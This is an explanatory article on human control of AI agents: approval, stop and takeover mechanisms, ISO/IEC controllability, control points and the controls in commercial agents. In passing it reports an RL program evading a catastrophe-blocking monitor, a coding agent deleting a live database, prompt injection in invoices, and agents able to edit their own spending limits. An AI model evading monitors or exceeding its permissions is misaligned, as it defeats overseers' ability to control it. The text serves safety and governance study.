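# Human-in-the-loop control of AI systems: control points, takeover and their limits

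## Background: operators, automated systems and the loop

Human control of an AI system means that a person can intervene in what the system does while it runs. The person can allow or refuse an action before it happens, pause or stop one already under way, or take over the task and finish it by hand. An operator is a person who supervises a running system and can intervene in this way. Examples include a driver in an automated car, a bank employee who reviews a fraud detector's alerts, and a programmer who watches an AI system edit code.

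Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as the common recommendation for automated assistance, from healthcare to business, and notes that governance frameworks now call on people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. The loop is the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and takes in the result. How much a person can influence that cycle depends heavily on the kind of system.

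### Three kinds of system

According to Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), a driver parking an ordinary car assesses the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, and the software makes the small corrections. Nobody could approve each correction in this kind of continuous control, since they come two to ten times a second. But the driver can stop the car while a group of preschoolers walks past, or briefly take the wheel to keep the car off the soil around a tree. The car may keep moving while the driver decides, so hesitation also has consequences.

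In a loan or fraud system, the software assesses each application or suspicious payment, and a person can read, reject or change the verdict before it takes effect. Herrmann gives an example from industry, in which sensors detect pressure fluctuations in a pump and the software recommends a replacement. Before the repair order goes out, someone has to check whether the pump is really likely to fail and whether the cost is justified, especially in the first months, when false alarms are frequent. A loan application can usually wait a day for this kind of check, but a card payment has to be decided while the customer stands at the till, so some of these systems leave a person little more time than a car does.

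The third kind is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. At its centre is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Text alone does not send an email or delete a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, is explicit that the model never runs anything on its own. One cycle of an agent goes as follows:

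1. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs (a file name, say, or an amount and an account number).
3. The surrounding software runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model outputs something other than a tool call, usually a message to the user.

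Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command on the user's machine, adds the printed text to the conversation and queries the model again. Eventually the model outputs a message that the diagram has been added, and control returns to the user. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of these tool calls before that point.

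Between the second step and the third, nothing has happened outside the model. A programmer can add a check there, such as a question to the user, and the tool will not run until the answer comes. The check has to go in the software that runs the tool, which for most tools belongs to the company that built the agent. But Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the customer's software receives anything.

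An agent resembles both of the other systems. Each tool call is a separate item that can wait for a decision, like a loan application. But the calls also build on one another, as steering movements do, so someone who looks only at the hundredth call may have trouble judging it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose that a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and an invoice for €4,000 comes in.

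With a human in the loop, an AI agent fills in a bank transfer, and a firm's bookkeeper has to press "confirm" before any money moves. With a human on the loop, the agent schedules the transfer itself, and the bookkeeper sees it in a list and has ten minutes to cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the agent sends the money, and the bookkeeper finds out from the bank statement.

The difference is clearest when the bookkeeper is at lunch. In the first version, the supplier waits for the money. In the second, the payment goes through as it would have if the bookkeeper had looked at it and found nothing wrong, and the bank's records may not show which happened. The third version runs the same way whether or not anyone is at the desk. When the person is slow to respond, a system with a human in the loop is therefore delayed, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead without the check.

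Writers on weapons use the same division. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. According to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz defined human-on-the-loop weapons a little differently. Their example is an anti-missile battery that must fire faster than a person can react. It fires without approval, but a human can stop future firing.

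"On the loop" covers both a bookkeeper who can cancel this €4,000 transfer and one who can only switch the agent off afterwards. Switching the agent off protects only later payments, and if the €4,000 went to a fraudster's account, it may be gone for good. The category also shades into "out of the loop", because a ten-minute window for cancelling allows real supervision, while a two-second window allows almost none. Scharre and Horowitz treated the distinctions as matters of degree.

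Everyday usage is looser still. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article about military AI, people generally use the phrase to mean only that somebody is directly involved to some degree. By that definition, the bookkeeper would be in the loop just for having told the agent in January to pay all invoices. The narrower sense, in which the system cannot complete the action until a person acts, is more useful for judging safety because one can test it by having the person not act and checking whether the payment still goes through.

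In the narrow sense, the phrase applies to a single action, so one system may mix all three arrangements. The same agent may read invoices unsupervised but need a person to approve every payment. OpenAI's early 2025 browsing agent, Operator, worked in roughly this way. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes a demonstration in which the agent booked a restaurant table, called a car and bought concert tickets, but at certain moments switched to a "takeover mode" in which the user typed in login credentials or payment details.

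Mixing is partly a necessity. If a person spent ten seconds on each of 300 tool calls, the approvals would take 50 minutes. Herrmann cites European Union guidelines that say human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Herrmann goes further, arguing that a system should be replaced or reconfigured if users routinely have to step in, and that intervention should be an exception after which the system can resume. That seems right for a parking assistant, but it is harder to accept for a payment agent. A firm may want a signature on every large transfer however well the agent performs, much as it would with a junior employee.

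People who build machine-learning systems also use "human in the loop" in an older and quite different sense, to refer to the people who select, clean and label training data, or who score a model's answers so that further training can improve them. These people shape what the system will tend to do, but they usually do their work before a customer starts the system, and they cannot stop a particular payment or car. A company can truthfully advertise an AI product as having humans in the loop in this sense even if the product has no operator.

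### From undersea arms to AI agents

The idea of supervising a machine instead of working it directly is much older than language models. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it through industrial history. People ran steam engines by hand with valves and switches. Industrial robots such as the Unimate ran sequences engineers had written in advance, and airliner autopilots left the pilot to set boundaries and watch. Engineers came to call the general scheme supervisory control. A device with its own sensors, motors and computer makes decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

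Much of the early thinking concerned work on the sea floor. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and robots could not do one-off repair jobs there on their own, so engineers looked for an option between the two. One experimental system of the late 1970s let the operator teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by storing a series of positions, which the computer then ran through. The operator could interrupt the sequence by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control arm. Pulling caused problems because the control arm and the working arm were no longer in matching positions by then.

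Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this field and asked how the operator's part changes with the degree of automation. Their answer became the best-known scale in the subject, a ladder of ten levels. In the form in which later researchers usually give it, and with a payment as the example, the ladder looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
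|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: a person decides on the payment and makes it |
| 2 | Lists all the possible payments |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Makes the recommended payment if a person approves |
| 6 | Makes it after a limited time unless a person vetoes it |
| 7 | Makes it, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Makes it, and informs a person only on request |
| 9 | Makes it, and informs a person only if the program selects it for reporting |
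| 10 | Decides and pays, with no regard to any person |

The bookkeeper who must press "confirm" before a payment is made is at level 5, and the one who has ten minutes to cancel it is at level 6. From level 7 upwards nobody can prevent the payment, although a person at level 7 learns of it soon enough to stop the next one. The anti-missile battery is roughly at level 7.

The ladder's weakness is that it gives a whole system one number. A fraud detector may gather account records and calculate a risk score with no human help, yet leave the decision to freeze an account entirely to an employee. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function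 to a different level. In the fraud detector, automation is high for acquiring and analysing information and low for selecting the decision. It may also be high for carrying out the action, if one click by the employee freezes the account, sends a letter to the customer and files a report with the regulator.

Human control therefore depends on more than a person's position at the moment of decision. The employee who decides on the freeze sees the records the software gathered and the score it calculated. If the software left out the one record that explained the payment, the employee still formally makes the decision, but without that record.

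Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who proposed the four-function model, also stressed that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and that it can impose new coordination demands on the operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had argued more sharply that automating industrial plants may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers usually left the operator to handle abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, without the daily practice that had made it manageable.

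In 2020, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC issued a technical report that links controllability to reliable mechanisms for an operator to take over from an AI system. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report as a national standard. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) adds terms for the parts of such mechanisms, including "control point" for a place in a system's interface where someone can apply control.

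### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

Agents now run for long stretches on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models did not fully explain it and that people could already have given existing models more autonomy than they did. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on Martin Fowler's website, covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks. An operator can't watch continuously for that long, so these agents work unattended most of the time.

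Many agents also act through their users' accounts. An agent's emails come from the user's address, and its purchases go on the user's card. The recipient of an email often cannot tell whether the user read it before it was sent. A mistake by a chatbot that only answers questions does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a mistaken tool call may move money or delete files before the user sees it.

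The classic operator looked after one plant, one aircraft or one mechanical arm. Companies are expected to deploy AI agents by the thousands before long, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). A company with thousands of agents cannot give each one its own human supervisor without losing much of the savings it hoped for, so supervisors will have to divide their attention among many agents.

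Despite all this, keeping a human in the loop remains a popular recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design actively degrades human oversight. They point out that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are urged in guidelines and on-screen messages to audit outputs, review claims and double-check for mistakes. They judge that the mechanisms users would need to do this well are virtually absent.

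## Controllability: what a system needs before anyone can intervene

A person can approve, stop or take over a task only if someone has built the system to respond. In the 2024 technical specification from ISO/IEC, TS 8200, controllability is the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. It depends on two conditions:

- The system can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it.
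- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A controller is an authorised person or another external agent, which can be a monitoring program. ISO/IEC hold that an AI system does not control itself, and they treat the part of a system that makes intervention possible as separate from the part that does the AI work. Adding a "hold" button to a payment agent therefore makes it more controllable, but training it to be cautious with large sums does not. The definition does not specify who the controller is, so a manufacturer may be able to shut down a robot from headquarters while the person standing next to it has no way to intervene.

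### States and transitions

A state is a stage of a system's operation, recognisable from internal values or outward behaviour. A transition is a change of state, which an operator's instruction, an automatic rule or an outside event can cause. A condition may be sufficient to cause a transition or only necessary for it. Approval is usually only necessary, since an approved payment, for example, still needs enough money in the account. A stop command should be sufficient, because a stop that has to wait for the agent to finish its current step may come too late.

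Transitions take time. When a car speeds up, air resistance and stability change, and the car's electronics keep adjusting until it settles at the new speed. Transitions can also have irreversible side effects. Restoring a payment agent to its state before a transfer, for example, does not return the money.

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe too. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a connection has dropped, a component has failed or the computer has run out of memory.

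Whether a system is safe is separate from whether it works as specified. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that overestimates an applicant's risk and blocks a loan that should have been approved. The system has failed, but the failure does not in itself put it in an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, since the definition does not specify whose unwanted consequences count. A system can also be unsafe while working as specified. Suppose a firm's agent has to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order, and a fraudster has changed the supplier's account number in the firm's records. The agent pays the fraudster exactly as specified, so a status light that shows normal operation is poor evidence of safety.

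### A payment agent as a state machine

Engineers often represent a system as a finite state machine, a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The supplier-payment agent might have five states: planning, waiting for approval, executing, paused and stopped.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model requests a run of payments | Waiting for approval |
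| Planning | The model reports that the task is finished | Stopped |
| Waiting for approval | The bookkeeper approves | Executing |
| Waiting for approval | The bookkeeper refuses | Planning |
| Executing | The run of payments ends | Planning |
| Planning, waiting or executing | The bookkeeper presses "pause" | Paused |
| Paused | The bookkeeper presses "resume" | Planning |
| Any state except stopped | The bookkeeper presses "stop" | Stopped |

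Suppose the programmer forgot to make "pause" and "stop" work during execution, so the software checks the buttons only between runs. The bookkeeper approves 40 payments and then notices that several account numbers are wrong. Pressing "stop" has no effect until the fortieth payment has gone out. The agent is in an out-of-control state for the whole run, although it is controllable immediately before and after. This kind of gap is easy to find on paper by checking whether each state has a path to "stopped".

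A hidden state is harder to spot. Suppose the bank rejects a payment, and a background program retries it every hour even while the agent is paused. The screen then shows "Paused" for two different states, and money can still move in one of them. The stop command would work in both, but the bookkeeper sees no reason to use it.

ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough for people to test and act on them, and can be entered through defined operations. Qualified people should also be able to observe each state, for example through logs, a requirement that "paused with retries running" does not meet.

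### Kalman's stricter definition

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has had a stricter definition of controllability since 1960. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman called a state controllable if some input can bring the system from that state to zero, which represents the desired resting point, in finite time. A system is completely controllable if every state is controllable.

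For simple systems there is an exact test. Let x be a list of n numbers that describes the state, and let u be the input. In a linear system with constant coefficients, the state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the numbers affect one another without any input, and B describes where the input enters. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives the condition (in different letters) as the rank of the matrix

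[B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(n-1)B].

The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns, and the system is completely controllable exactly when the rank equals n. Roughly, B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state directly, and AB contains the directions in which the system's own behaviour then carries that push. If the columns together do not cover a direction, no input can move the state that way.

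Take A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, this is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = 2x₂.

Here AB is (1, 0), the same as B, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of the 2 that controllability requires. The input u does not appear in the second equation, so if x₂ starts at 1, it exceeds 400 after three units of time whatever the operator does.

With B = (1, 1), the columns would be (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the rank would be 2. One input can then steer both variables because they grow at different rates. If they grew at the same rate, with A = diag(1, 1), the columns would again be identical. The input would affect both variables but not the difference between them. Kalman described such a case, with two identical components connected in parallel.

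The strength of the input also matters. Kalman noted that when the input has a maximum strength, any part of a system that grows on its own can be controlled only from a limited range of starting values. For example, suppose dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. From x = 0.5, the input u = −1 brings x down to zero. At x = 1, the strongest input can only hold x still, and above 1, x grows whatever the input. With no input, x grows from 0.5 to 1 in about 0.7 units of time. An operator who waits longer than that can no longer bring x back to zero, even though the equation and the limits on the input haven't changed.

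Kalman defined observability separately from controllability. A system is observable if one can work out its state from measurements of its output over a finite time. Any linear system splits into four parts: one both controllable and observable, one only controllable, one only observable, and one neither. ISO/IEC uses "controllability" to cover both properties.

In another respect, ISO/IEC require less than Kalman's complete controllability. The operator needs to be able to bring the system into a set of acceptable target states, not every possible state. In a finite state machine, complete controllability would mean that inputs can take the machine from any state to any other. The payment agent fails this test because no input can take it out of "stopped". This is good for the bookkeeper, since the agent should not restart after being stopped.

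### Systems that learn

Engineers cannot apply the rank condition to a large neural network or list all of its states. The network's behaviour is strongly nonlinear and involves a huge number of variables, so there is no fixed A and B to put into the matrix. ISO/IEC acknowledge that designers cannot determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, and that unidentified states can therefore always exist.

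The idea of feedback applies better to AI systems. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, point out that engineers learned to control jet engines and chemical reactors without a full analytical description of them, by measuring and correcting a few relevant quantities. In a similar method for language models, a sensor estimates a feature such as negativity from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the feature leaves a chosen range, a controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity while the text remained about as natural as before.

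Such corrections need access to the model's internal state, which most operators lack. A user can send a prompt and look at the result, but cannot read or change that state directly. Amo Alonso and Pavone accept user intervention as a last line of defence, but argue that it should not be the only one, because the model's internal processes have already run by the time the user steps in.

For outsiders, sampling can take the place of the rank condition. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, pick a measurable feature of the output, such as the formality of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N intervals. They then send the model many random requests from the same starting prompt and record which intervals the answers fall into. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing every interval that a share p or more of the requests lead to, they need m samples,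 where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With ten intervals and both δ and p set to 0.05, this takes 104 requests. Repeating the procedure from many starting prompts and keeping only the intervals that appear every time gives an estimate of what a user can obtain regardless of how the conversation began.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories of a given formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples in the first request, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Covering the scale is easier than hitting a requested point on it. In a separate test without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

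These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and controllability improved with size, so the failures are weak evidence about current agents. The method's guarantees also hold only for the chosen requests, measurement and starting prompts. With p at 0.05, the sampling may miss an interval that one request in a hundred leads to, which is a serious gap if an attacker is looking for a rare harmful output.

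The five-state diagram avoids most of these problems because it describes the software around the model. "Planning" covers more internal model states than anyone could list, but the software can block a tool call whatever the model outputs. A programmer can check every transition in the diagram, but nobody can check in the same way whether the model will propose a bad payment that looks like a good one. The bookkeeper therefore still has to work out when to press the stop button, even if the button works.

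### Oversight, explanation and good aims

People often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures meant to prevent failures before or while a system runs. Oversight happens after the fact or as part of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to avoid future ones. A €5,000 limit programmed into the payment agent and the bookkeeper's "confirm" button are both forms of control, while a monthly audit of the bank statements is oversight.

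Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, counts as oversight even though it takes place before release. It prevents nothing until someone acts on the findings, and Manheim and Homewood stress that preventive oversight ultimately requires control.

Whether a person oversees a system or is a human in its loop also depends on where the system's boundary lies. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. The inspector provides oversight if the line counts as a separate system, but is a human in the loop if the line and the inspector count as one system. The physical arrangement is the same in both cases, and they regard the choice as a management decision, though one with practical consequences.

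ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is true when the oversight is meant to prevent harm. Oversight after the fact is possible without it. An auditor can review the records of a system that nobody could have stopped, and a court can hold its owner liable.

Manheim and Homewood also make a stronger claim, which they trace to early control theory, that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They argue that if the context changes or nothing constrains what the system may do, it becomes impossible to design controls that limit its failures. This is convincing for rules that have to anticipate every failure. A simple stop requires much less, since cutting off an agent's access to the bank works even if nobody understands the agent.

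Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output, and how much of it they need also depends on the intervention. Liu and Xu hold that humans must understand how an AI system makes decisions if they are to intervene effectively. ISO/IEC come close to the opposite view, that controllability can be important precisely where a system is not fully explainable. Each view is right for some interventions. A bookkeeper can block a transfer to an unfamiliar account without knowing why the agent chose it. A loan officer deciding whether to overturn a refusal needs to know what it was based on, and will otherwise either defer to the software or guess.

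Good aims are something else again. A fraudster's agent may obey its owner perfectly and be fully controllable. Conversely, an agent might pay the right suppliers every time and have no stop command at all. Its owner would have no complaint until the day the firm's instructions turned out to be wrong. (Whether a capable system would have reason to resist a stop command is a question for a later section.)

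### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent with a stop button has placed 30 transfers in the bank's queue for the evening. The bookkeeper presses "stop" at noon. The agent halts at once and the screen shows "Stopped", but the bank still sends all 30 payments at six o'clock.

If the system is the agent alone, it meets both of ISO/IEC's conditions, because it displayed its state correctly and obeyed the instruction. If the system includes the queue, it meets neither, because the display was misleading and no instruction reached the transfers. The definition does not specify where the system ends, but the requirements for effective control give more guidance. According to ISO/IEC, control has to work as intended and go through the correct span of control, meaning the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. The bookkeeper's purpose was to stop money from leaving the account, so the span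 has to include a way to cancel queued transfers. Without one, the queue is like x₂ in the equations above, which is unaffected by anything the operator does to x₁.

In the opposite case, an agent obeys every command immediately but has no screen or log and sends no messages. The bookkeeper can stop it at any time but never knows what it is doing. This agent fits the one-sentence definition of controllability, since a person can intervene, but it fails the condition that the system represent its state to the controller. The condition is the better guide because most interventions depend on the current state. Someone steering a car needs to know where it is before choosing which way to turn.

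Stopping is an exception because the same command works whatever state the payment agent is in. The blind bookkeeper could still stop the agent on a schedule, or when a supplier calls to ask about a strange payment. ISO/IEC allows the controller to observe a system through its physical behaviour, so outside evidence such as a bank statement might count as a view of the state, though it shows only payments that have already gone out.

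## Control points: where a person can act on the system

A control point is a place in a system's interface where someone can apply control. According to ISO/IEC, it can be a software function, a physical part such as a switch, or a component that receives signals. The payment agent's control points include its "confirm" button, the setting that caps its payments, and the power switch of the computer it runs on.

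Each purpose needs its own span of control, or set of control points. A person can use the "refuse" button to block a single payment, but not to halt all payments. A system can have dozens of control points and still have none that serve the purpose at hand.

Some things work as control points although nobody designed them for it. The bookkeeper could stop the agent's payments by moving all the money out of the account it pays from, but that might also stop the payroll. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes similar incidents in which users could not halt agents through the interface they had used to direct them, and finally stopped them by physical or administrative means.

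The term "control points" is also used more loosely to refer to people. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the national edition of ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24028:2020, names two human roles as "human-in-the-loop control points". One is the decision maker, who weighs the system's output but can decide otherwise. The other is the domain expert, who gives feedback on the results so that people can reassess how much to trust the system and improve it. An expert may spot a spurious correlation, or make sense of a result using data the system doesn't have.

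In a bank, the decision maker might be a loan officer who reads a risk score and lends anyway. The domain expert might be a credit specialist who goes through a month of refusals and notices that the software penalises people who have recently moved house. The loan officer can change the case at hand. The specialist's feedback helps only later applicants, and only if someone adjusts the software. In the narrow sense of the phrase, then, only the loan officer is in the loop. (Who is entitled to hold either role is a matter for the section on authority and law.)

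### During training

The earliest control points are in training, before the system has any users. Training software usually saves copies of the model at intervals, so an engineer can pause the run, test the latest copy, and resume or go back to an earlier one. These controls are enough as long as the model has only processed text or played in a simulation, but a robot that learns by trying out movements can break something before anyone pauses the run.

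*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used three Atari video games to test a way to prevent such accidents. The programs playing the games used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the program chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person blocked it and sent a safe action to the game instead, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it did the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

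No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had picked simple ones to prevent. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the program replay part of the first level for extra points, and the program eventually found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Programs that were only penalised, not blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the games.

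The method costs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The method also requires a game slow enough for a person to follow, and catastrophes that a different action at the last moment can still avert.

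People can also step in during training to teach the system. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and fit timing belts. It starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations. While the robot practises, an operator with a 3D mouse can override its movements at any step. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations and continues to learn from them.

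The trained robots succeeded in every test trial, usually 100 per task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took six. Robots that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%, although on most tasks they had the same amount of human input. Corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% for inserting a memory card and zero for assembling a car dashboard. Robots learned to flip an object in a pan with 100% success without corrections, but a person could hardly have intervened usefully in that task. In the training runs that Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero.

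They also warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot. Doing so makes the software overestimate how promising the robot's own position was, which can make training unstable.

Much of this teaching can now be automated. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares HIL-SERL with a system that chooses automatically between the robot's own policy, a scripted plan and a correction towards a demonstrated path. Across five tasks, a person controlled 54% of the training steps under HIL-SERL and 0.77% under the new system, while average success rose from 84% to 90%. Automated or human assistance still covered 56% of the new system's steps, so the robot did not need less help overall. The new system kept human takeover as a safety override, which people used mainly early on, when the untrained robot got into unsafe states.

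### While the system runs

Once an agent is in use, a person can act on a task at five points: when setting the goal, approving a plan, approving an action, watching execution and reviewing the result.

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct when the person sets the goal, because the system has not yet acted. For example, "Pay the outstanding invoices" does not specify whether to pay an invoice that the firm is disputing. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a study of coding agents in which clarifying questions improved success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. They argue that no model, however capable, can supply information that only the user has.

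A plan is short enough to read, but it leaves out detail. The bookkeeper can strike the disputed invoice from a list of planned payments, but may not see that an account number is wrong, because the agent has not yet filled in the transfer. Approving each action lets the bookkeeper see the exact amount and account number in the tool call, but produces far more items to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, found that some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

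Watching lets a person catch problems that become visible only over several steps, such as an agent paying the same supplier twice under two names. It works only if the steps are slow enough to follow and the person can intervene.

Reviewing a result gives a person control only if the result has not yet taken effect. Reviewing a bank statement, for example, can't prevent the transactions on it. A coding agent can make its changes in a separate copy of the program, so that they don't affect the original until a developer merges them. The coding agent Devin has a checkpoint of this kind, as well as an earlier one for its plan.

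Not every agent offers all five places. The index found six that could start by themselves when an email arrived or a database changed, and then run with no human involvement. The person who sets up such an agent has to anticipate problems.

### Beneath the model

A rule such as "never pay more than €5,000" can be in the prompt or in the software that makes the payment. In the prompt, the rule is text that the model processes along with everything else. The model may misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in an invoice (prompt injection). Payment software applies the rule by comparing the requested amount with the limit. If the model requests a transfer of €40,000, the software rejects it, whether the model misunderstood the rule, never received it or followed the attacker's instruction.

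Control points of this kind exist at several levels below the model:

- Permissions determine which tools and files the agent can use. If it may read only one folder, the software can check every attempt against that rule.
- Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Without a key to the payroll account, the agent cannot pay from it, and an administrator can revoke a key while the agent is running.
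- Spending limits cap a single payment or a day's total.
- Network access determines which other computers the agent can reach. OpenAI's Codex has network access switched off by default.
- The process is the running program itself, which the operating system can end.

Controls at lower levels are generally harder to bypass. According to Wang and colleagues, a bug in the application or a successful prompt injection may defeat a check inside the application, but bypassing a check in the operating system requires a flaw in the operating system itself. A control point also has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit the settings file that contains its spending limit, so it is better to set the limit at the bank.

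Many rules for agents do not have this protection. Of the 14 policy mechanisms that Wang and colleagues counted in commercial products, five depended on the model's compliance. These are mainly mechanisms that ordinary users can write in plain language, while rules with firmer enforcement usually require a programmer or an administrator.

Even a firmly enforced limit blocks only what the person who set it anticipated. A €5,000 cap, for example, does not stop a fraudulent invoice for €4,000. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that allowed the agent to write to live systems during development work. Settings also tend to loosen over time, because users add a permission each time they click "always allow" and few go back to remove any. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing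 permissions again.

### What existing agents offer

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems, including commercial products and research prototypes. They took screenshots of the interfaces, grouped elements with similar functions, and arrived at six recurring patterns:

| Pattern | What a person can do | Main difficulty |
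|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps, live or afterwards | The displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its output |
| Control transfer | Pause or stop the agent, or take over the task | Some actions may be half finished or need undoing |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive page, such as a bank's | A person who is present may not be paying attention |
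| Custom rules | Decide when the agent has to ask for approval | Rules may be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge users towards approving |
| Editable memory | Inspect, correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers may bury the option in a menu |
| Sandboxes | See that the agent is working in an isolated environment | The display rarely shows whether the isolation still holds |

Some of these patterns are not control points. A display of the agent's steps, for example, doesn't let a person change what the agent does, though it may help them see when to use a control. The analysis is a catalogue of designs, so it cannot show how common each pattern is or how well people use it.

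Wang and colleagues compared the controls in 21 commercial agents as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can access, such as files, tools or the network, 15 had approvals for individual actions, and 14 let people write policies. None used a mechanism that automatically compares each action with the user's original intent, although researchers have proposed several. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies have found human participation more reliable. That may be true, but an approval prompt is also easy to build and lets a company point out afterwards that the user agreed, so the counts are better evidence of what companies sell than of which controls work.

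The quality of these controls varies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to ask little while giving the user little control or insight. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permissions policy, with no way to approve in advance, whereas its agent mode gave the model a remote browser. Stop controls are more common, though not universal. The 2025 index found documented pause or stop mechanisms in 20 of its 30 agents, and four that acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

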